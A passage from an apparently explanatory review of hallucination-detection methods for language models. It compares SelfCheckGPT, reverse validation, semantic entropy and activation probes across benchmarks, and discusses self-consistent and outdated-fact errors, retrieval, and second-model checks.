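| Focus (uses the model's internals) | 46.7 | 62.0% | 50 | 86 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 40.5 | 55.0% | 46 | 103 |
| Semantic entropy | 35.6 | 62.7% | 31 | 65 |
| Search for self-contradictions | 30.9 | 65.7% | 23 | 48 |
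| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 23.7 | 42.0% | 27 | 123 |

With the new threshold, the accuracy of SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore variant rose from 27% to 55%, but its F1 stayed about the same. It flagged 59% of the bad passages and 46% of the good ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. So the old threshold explains why the variant flagged everything, but not why it barely distinguishes good PHD passages from bad ones.

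The NLI variant flagged 55% of the sound passages and only 35% of the bad ones, so reversing all of its outputs would have made it more accurate. Something in the set-up may have gone wrong. Fang and colleagues conclude that NLI models have a limited ability to compare texts, but a weak comparison method should give results near chance, not well below it, and the NLI variant did far better than the BERTScore one in Manakul and colleagues' experiments.

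GCA had the best F1 and accuracy in this comparison, but Fang and colleagues did not include the list variant of reverse validation. That variant's published results on the same passages (an F1 of 59.1 and an accuracy of 72.3%) are better than GCA's on both measures, and it uses far fewer model calls.

The evidence that GCA beats even the question variant is thin. The paper reports a significant difference in F1 (*p* = 0.049), but that value matches a paired t-test on just three pairs of scores, one for each dataset. One of the three datasets is also a subset of another.

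That subset contains WikiBio's only 12 sound passages, along with 48 bad ones. Flagging all 60 would give an F1 of 88.9, and only GCA did better, with 90.5. SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore variant got 88.8 with an accuracy of 83.3%, which implies it caught about 40 of the 48 bad passages and wrongly flagged about 2 of the 12 sound ones. So it can separate GPT-3's best passages from its worst, even though it mostly fails on ChatGPT's. However, the threshold was chosen on the same 60 passages, which raises any detector's score.

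### Time and tokens

The list variant did better on PHD, but it used 510 tokens and 7.3 seconds per passage, about 1.7 times the tokens and 2.7 times the time of the question variant. SelfCheckGPT was the slowest method but used only 436 tokens. That's too few for more than a handful of passage-length samples, so it probably spent much of its time comparing sentences.

OpenHalDet, the June 2026 comparison of 16 detectors, timed SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore variant and perplexity on one data-centre GPU with Llama 3.2 3B. The SelfCheckGPT variant took 444 seconds for up to 100 answers. Nearly all of that time was spent generating five extra samples per answer, and the comparison itself took only about 0.1 seconds per answer. Perplexity, which reuses the probabilities from the original answer, took 4.5 seconds, about a hundredth of the time. Its average AUROC over the four datasets in this test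 was 0.77, compared with 0.79 for SelfCheckGPT.

### SelfCheckGPT on newer models

Li and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on four open models in OpenHalDet's main experiments. The table shows the average AUROC over 17 datasets. The ranks are out of 17 entries, because the two variants of SelfCheckGPT are listed separately.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
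| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.69 (4th) | 0.72 (6th) | 0.59 (14th) | 0.60 (14th) |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.68 (8th) | 0.70 (8th) | 0.62 (8th) | 0.62 (10th) |
| Perplexity | 0.66 (10th) | 0.73 (5th) | 0.65 (5th) | 0.69 (6th) |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67 (9th) | 0.70 (7th) | 0.72 (3rd) | 0.71 (3rd) |
| Best detector | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

SelfCheckGPT ranks in the upper half of the detectors on the Llama models and in the middle or near the bottom on the Qwen models. The best detector scores 6 to 7 points higher than SelfCheckGPT's better variant on Llama and 13 points higher on Qwen. On seven selected datasets with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore variant averaged 0.67 and the best detector averaged 0.80.

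The best detectors in the table are white-box probes, but they had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers from the same model and dataset, while SelfCheckGPT had no training.

Self-evaluation also involved no training. It asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "false". This is close to the direct judging that failed completely on PHD, but here it beats SelfCheckGPT by 8 to 9 points on the Qwen models. The newer models may be better at it. Most of the answers are also much shorter than a PHD passage, and a probability can show uncertainty even when the model's verdict would be "true".

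Scores differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant reached 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B, the highest score of any detector. On questions that require applying a scientific theorem, the same variant scored 0.53 with the same model.

These results are less reliable than they look. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, so the results measure agreement with a model, not with people. None of the published results is below 0.5, apparently because the benchmark reverses a detector's scores when they point the wrong way. This makes weak detectors look better than they are, because someone using one on unlabelled text wouldn't know when to reverse the scores.

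### InterrogateLLM on newer models

OpenHalDet doesn't include InterrogateLLM, but Deng and colleagues used it in October 2026 as one of ten baselines for their own detector, CHORD. They ran the comparison on seven datasets with eight Llama, Qwen and Ministral models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

InterrogateLLM was the best baseline on all eight models. Its AUROC averaged 0.715 and varied by only 0.03 between models, while semantic entropy averaged about 0.70. CHORD averaged 0.804 and beat InterrogateLLM by 8 to 9 points on every model.

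CHORD is white-box and needs labelled training data, but not from the model it checks. The researchers trained it on data from two model families and tested it on the third. Under the same conditions, four older white-box methods fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. One of them, SAPLMA, is the best detector on two of the four models in OpenHalDet, where it could train on data from the model it was checking. SelfCheckGPT had a similar problem on PHD, where a threshold learned from one model's text didn't carry over to another's.

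The older methods' scores partly recovered, to averages of 0.64 to 0.68, when the methods were trained and tested on the same model but different datasets. They still scored below InterrogateLLM, which needs no training. A simple reverse check can therefore be the better choice for someone with a new model and no labelled answers.

It would be tempting to combine the two studies into one ranking, but their results don't fit together. All seven of CHORD's datasets also appear in OpenHalDet in some form, and both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. The averages over those seven datasets should therefore be similar:

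| Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC | OpenHalDet | CHORD study |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Perplexity wins by 15 points in one study and loses by 6 in the other. Among other differences, Deng and colleagues label a refusal to answer as truthful, while Li and colleagues leave refusals out. Whatever caused the reversal, we can't tell from InterrogateLLM's score of 0.715 whether it would beat SelfCheckGPT in the same test.

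Neither study includes PHD or reverse validation. The PHD scores above all come from work published in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about how reverse validation would perform with a current model. A newer model would probably identify more of the subjects, which should reduce false alarms. It might also identify the right subject more easily despite a wrong detail, which would increase misses.

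### Good scores from surface cues

A detector can agree with human labels for reasons largely unrelated to what it is supposed to check. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this on step-by-step reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Some detectors are meant to judge a model's reasoning by comparing several of its attempts at a problem, but they might be comparing only the final answers.

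The researchers changed the attempts in two ways and left the reasoning alone. In one test they replaced every final answer with the correct one. In the other they deleted the steps that announce the answer. Each problem kept its original label, so a detector that really judges the reasoning should do about equally well in both tests. They used five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, and four sets of problems in science, mathematics, causal reasoning and tracking objects. Some of the AUROC scores were:

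| Detector | Problems and model | Correct answer inserted | Answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (compares reasoning and answers) | Science, Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| RACE | Object tracking, Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | Mathematics, Nemotron 30B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore consistency | Science, Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

RACE is meant to assess reasoning, yet its score moved 35 points in one case and 21 points in the opposite direction in the other. Semantic entropy fell to chance level on the mathematics problems for all five models when the final answers were the same. BERTScore, the comparison SelfCheckGPT used on PHD, was steady on the science problems but less steady elsewhere, falling from 0.65 to 0.36 on the causal problems with Nemotron.

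A detector that drops to chance isn't always faulty. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it has nothing to measure once all the answers agree. This is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the final answer is right, but it matters if a high score is taken as evidence that the detector has checked the steps.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector, TRACT, that uses only simple features of the text. It counts question marks and hedging words, measures how the length of the steps changes, and checks whether different attempts use the same words. It never tests whether a step is valid, but with the correct answers inserted, it still had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set, including 0.74 on the science problems with Gemma.

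Surface cues can help reveal errors, but they also depend on how a model writes. In long, wordy reasoning, a question may be part of a careful explanation rather than a sign of confusion. TRACT gives less weight to two of its three groups of features in such reasoning. Mistakes made in short, confident steps would presumably be harder for it to catch.

These tests used problems with one correct answer, so their results don't carry over directly to encyclopedia passages. A similar check for reverse validation would be to correct the errors in each bad PHD passage and run the detector again. If it still flagged the corrected passage, the first flag probably had more to do with an obscure subject or a differently spelled name than with the errors.

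## Which hallucinations do these detectors miss, and why?

Reverse validation missed the outdated figures in PHD's passages on the National Hockey League (31 teams) and the band Lacrimosa (13 studio albums). Yang and colleagues argue that no existing zero-resource method can catch such errors. These methods detect inconsistency, but a model that has learned an old figure well will repeat it every time. ChatGPT's training data extended beyond August 2021, so it may have included the league's new size in a few texts and the old size in many more.

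### A fixed model in a changing world

The argument doesn't depend on how a particular detector works. A zero-resource verdict depends on the text, the models used to check it, and chance in sampling. None of these changes when a hockey league admits a team. If a detector had a 90% chance of passing the sentence about 31 teams while it was true, it still has a 90% chance now that the sentence is false. So for any group of statements that were true and have since become false,

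recall after the change = false-alarm rate before the change

A detector that rarely flagged these statements by mistake will now miss nearly all of them. More samples or a better prompt can't prevent this, because the equation holds for every detector whose inputs stay the same.

Similar reasoning covers statements that were never true. Suppose every training text that mentions Mary Holt, a hypothetical chemist, gives her birth year as 1931. The model would be identical whether those texts were right or had all copied the same mistake, so any check that relies only on the model would produce the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

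In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that sees true statements one at a time and must eventually settle on whether everything a model can write is true. They prove that this is impossible for most collections of possible sets of true statements. For example, suppose the statements are numbered, the model can write any of them, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit are. A detector that has seen only numbers up to 100 can't tell whether 100 is the limit or 101 just hasn't come up yet. The task becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false.

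The theorem concerns a whole model and unlimited examples, so it doesn't give a miss rate for any particular check. Current chat models also don't quite fit its assumptions, because developers train them partly on answers that people have judged to be bad, which are a kind of labelled error.

Neither argument limits the detection of errors that come from uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and anyone could see the inconsistency without knowing the right date. In principle, a consistency check could catch every error of this kind.

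### How detectors do on outdated facts

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether existing detectors can identify facts that have changed since a model's training cutoff. They collected 1,342 facts from Wikidata about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, with the dates of every change, and wrote 3,511 questions about them. For each of six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, they marked a fact as changed if the answer in April 2026 differed from the answer at the model's training cutoff. Existing detectors, including semantic entropy, token probability and probes for truthfulness, separated changed facts from unchanged ones with average AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

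A probe that the researchers trained for this task scored 0.80 to 0.93. This is consistent with the argument above, because the probe learned from Wikidata's dated labels and every question contained a year. It estimates whether a fact is likely to have changed by that year but can't supply the new answer.

A simple formula can partly predict whether a fact has changed since the cutoff. If a post changed hands ρ times a year before the cutoff, the probability of at least one change in the next *t* years is roughly 1 − e^(−ρ*t*). For a post that changes hands every four years, that is 39% after two years. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.905 for the probe.

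The probe is useful for deciding what to look up. In a simulation where a system could check only 20% of the questions, the probe's choices included 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for the entropy of the answer's first token. Elbadry and colleagues haven't yet tested long answers that mix current and outdated facts, as the hockey passage probably did.

### Errors that a model repeats

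Outdated facts are one source of self-consistent errors, which are false statements that a model repeats each time it is asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Comparing repeated answers can therefore reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

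The researchers then measured how well four kinds of detector separated each type of error from correct answers. The ranges cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions:

| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
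| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree. It can do worse than chance, since the samples vary more often on correct answers than on these errors. The drops in the other rows are more informative, because the researchers did not use those measures to select the errors.

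The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, while SelfCheckGPT draws its samples at 1, where some of the answers that stayed the same at 0.5 would probably vary.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after this training, using 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Each model made 38 to 104 such errors before the training and 560 to 2,061 after it, an increase of 10 to 35 times. The trained models also gave more correct answers at that level of probability, but the share of all answers at that level that were right fell from 96% to 97% before the training to 74%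 to 89% after it.

These confident errors made up only about 5% to 16% of the trained models' mistakes, calculated from the published counts. But they are hard to catch by resampling, because 68% came out the same in ten new samples. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 before the training to 0.51 after it. That is surprisingly low if it covers all of the models' answers, because Tan and colleagues' models had the same training and semantic entropy still worked well on their errors that varied between samples.

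The researchers tried five fixes on Llama 3 8B without retraining it. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors, and voting among ten samples removed 7%. Changes to the training worked better. Compared with the usual method, limiting how strongly the training could favour one answer over another reduced Mistral 7B's confident errors by 35% after eight rounds, but by only 2% after one.

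### Persistent and random errors

How often a model repeats its errors also depends on the questions. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 older open models the same multiple-choice questions in different forms, for example with the options reordered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same. On the medical questions in Med-HALT, most errors changed, but this was almost invisible in overall accuracy. The chat version of Llama 2 13B stayed close to 35% accuracy in every arrangement, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed.

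On one question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, the base version of Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would expose the base model's error but make the instruction-tuned model's answer look reliable.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. Across the 16 models, they compared average detector scores for correct and incorrect answers, and for stable and unstable answers. Most detectors separated stable from unstable answers more clearly than correct from incorrect ones. But the version of SelfCheckGPT they tested gave significantly different scores to correct and incorrect answers on two of the three main datasets, and on one of them this separation was clearer than the one between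 stable and unstable answers. So its scores carry some information about correctness, probably because correctness and consistency often occur together.

### Wrong in one prompt, right in another

A model can make a confident error without having learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put irrelevant text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project. This sometimes made the model answer incorrectly.

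The researchers chose the confidence threshold that best separated these wrong answers from correct ones. In the main experiments, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above it. The problem was worse in instruction-tuned models. In one comparison, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while a fifth of the tuned model's had at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B did no better than the 9B version.

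The argument about fixed models doesn't apply to these errors, because the same model can give the right answer. Sampling again from the same prompt may repeat the mistake, but a plain question in a new prompt should often get the correct answer. This is a reason to prefer checks that ask a new question over checks that only resample, although Simhi and colleagues didn't compare the two.

### True details that look invented

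Consistency checks also have trouble with true facts that a model doesn't always mention. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes a check that splits five answers to the same question into claims and compares every pair. If *A* and *B* are the sets of claims in two answers, their agreement is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the number of shared claims divided by the number of different claims in total. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average agreement. Suppose two biographies each make ten true claims and have six in common. Together they contain 14 different claims, so their agreement is 6/14, or 0.43, and the score is 0.57. If the four unshared claims in each biography were all invented, the score would be exactly the same.

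SelfCheckGPT has this problem too when it counts a missing detail as unsupported. Suppose a model mentions Mary Holt's prize, which she did win, in one answer out of ten. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 samples will mention the prize, and its average score will be about 0.9. A wrong birth year that the model repeats in half of its answers will score about 0.5. Any threshold low enough to catch the wrong year will also flag the prize.

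Omission therefore causes false alarms. It also causes misses indirectly, because a user who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms lets more real errors through. Asking the model directly about the detail avoids the problem, since the model then has to address it. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these detectors' mistakes come from omission alone.

### One wrong detail about a famous subject

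Of the 100 passages about PHD's best-known subjects, 14 were hallucinated. Reverse validation missed 5 of those 14 with its list variant and 7 with its question variant, while cross-examination missed 13. SelfCheckGPT missed only one, but it flagged 96 of the 100 passages.

Such passages are hard partly because a famous name is easy to recover even when a detail is false. Outdated figures are another reason, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they explain why ChatGPT still makes mistakes about subjects that appear so often in its training data.

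Averaging sentence scores can also make a passage with a false sentence look less suspicious than a flawless one. Suppose true sentences about a famous person score 0.05 each and a false one scores 0.9. A passage with 19 true sentences and one false one averages 0.09. True sentences about an obscure person might score 0.2 each, because the model's other answers leave out more of the details. A flawless passage about the obscure person would then score about twice as high as the flawed passage about the famous one, so no threshold could flag only the flawed one. Using the highest sentence score would fix this example, but the longer a passage is, the more likely it would be to cause a false alarm because the other answers left out a true detail.

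### Looking things up

Retrieval gives a detector new information, so it can catch errors that a fixed model would keep repeating. But searching adds work, and it only helps if it runs on the right passages. If a zero-resource filter decides what to look up, it is most likely to skip passages with self-consistent errors. Checking some passages at random, or using a separate trigger for facts that change often, would catch some of these errors.

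Checking text against search results also produces mistakes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which searched the web to check names, dates, citations and similar details. They tested this labeller on 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages containing 904 planted errors. It found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct details. Errors in ordinary text may well be harder to find, since Wikipedia's content is easy to look up.

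*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes high-confidence hallucinations that persist even when the model is given evidence against them, so giving the evidence to the model that made the mistake may not be enough. Retrieval can also make answers less stable. When Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia search to their models, there were fewer errors overall, but many persistent errors became random ones. Different wordings of the same question often retrieved different documents.

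### Using a second model

Another model may have learned the fact that the first one got wrong. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They used this in a detector that gives the question and answer to a second model, trains a probe on each model's activations, and combines the two scores:

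score = (1 − λ) × (score from the original model) + λ × (score from the second model)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the probe's AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Most of the gain can come from the second model alone. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the original probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the original model's activations added nothing. A smaller second model can also help. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised the score to 0.845, although its own probe was slightly worse than the original.

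Running a second model takes more computation, and this version also needs labelled answers and access to activations. If someone instead asks another model for its own answer, a weaker model may reject true statements about subjects it has seen less often, as Llama-2 did with ChatGPT's passages. Two models can also share a popular misconception, and neither can detect a change that happened after both were trained.

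*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by using the larger model only in advance, to identify which of a smaller model's tokens are unusual. The finished detector then runs on the smaller model alone. Because the method doesn't treat the larger model's answers as the truth, it measures how typical an answer is and could still miss an error that both models make.

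### Reading the model's activations

Obeso and colleagues used their search-based labels to train probes that flag invented details as a model writes. The probe scores each token, and a name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. This helps when only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. The simpler version leaves the model unchanged, while a stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside it.

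On long factual answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the stronger one 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. With the threshold set so that 10% of correct details raised a false alarm, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented details and semantic entropy caught 39%. The probes did equally well on medical answers, which weren't in their training data, while semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.60.

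The researchers also tested whether a model could identify its own hallucinations by asking it, after it had answered, whether a particular sentence contained one. To keep the labels clear, they used only sentences whose checked details were all supported or all unsupported. On short trivia answers, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89. On long answers, this fell to between 0.58 and 0.68, even though the models could see the whole conversation and had to judge only one sentence at a time. The larger model did better, but training the models for this task helped very little. Good self-evaluation results on short questions are therefore weak evidence that the method will work on passages.

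Probes trained only on short answers have a similar problem. On long text, they scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text, however many short examples they had. Probes trained on long text did better at the reverse task, scoring less than 0.05 below short-answer probes on short answers. Labelling long answers is expensive, but the labels can be reused, because a probe trained on one model's answers usually did nearly as well on another model's.

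These probes use no outside sources when they run, but their training labels depend on web searches, and the probes inherit the labeller's mistakes. Like other white-box detectors, they need access to the model's activations. They aren't designed to catch false relations between real things, such as the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity.

The probes are also too inaccurate to use alone for deciding when a model should withhold an answer. When Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer as soon as a token scored too high, the remaining answers were more often correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

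Self-consistent errors may be difficult even for a detector with full access to the model. Obeso and colleagues don't report separate results for them, but Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower on them than on errors that vary. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, confident errors and confident correct answers developed similarly from layer to layer. The right answer was the model's top choice in about 4% of the confident errors and ranked below 50th in over a third.
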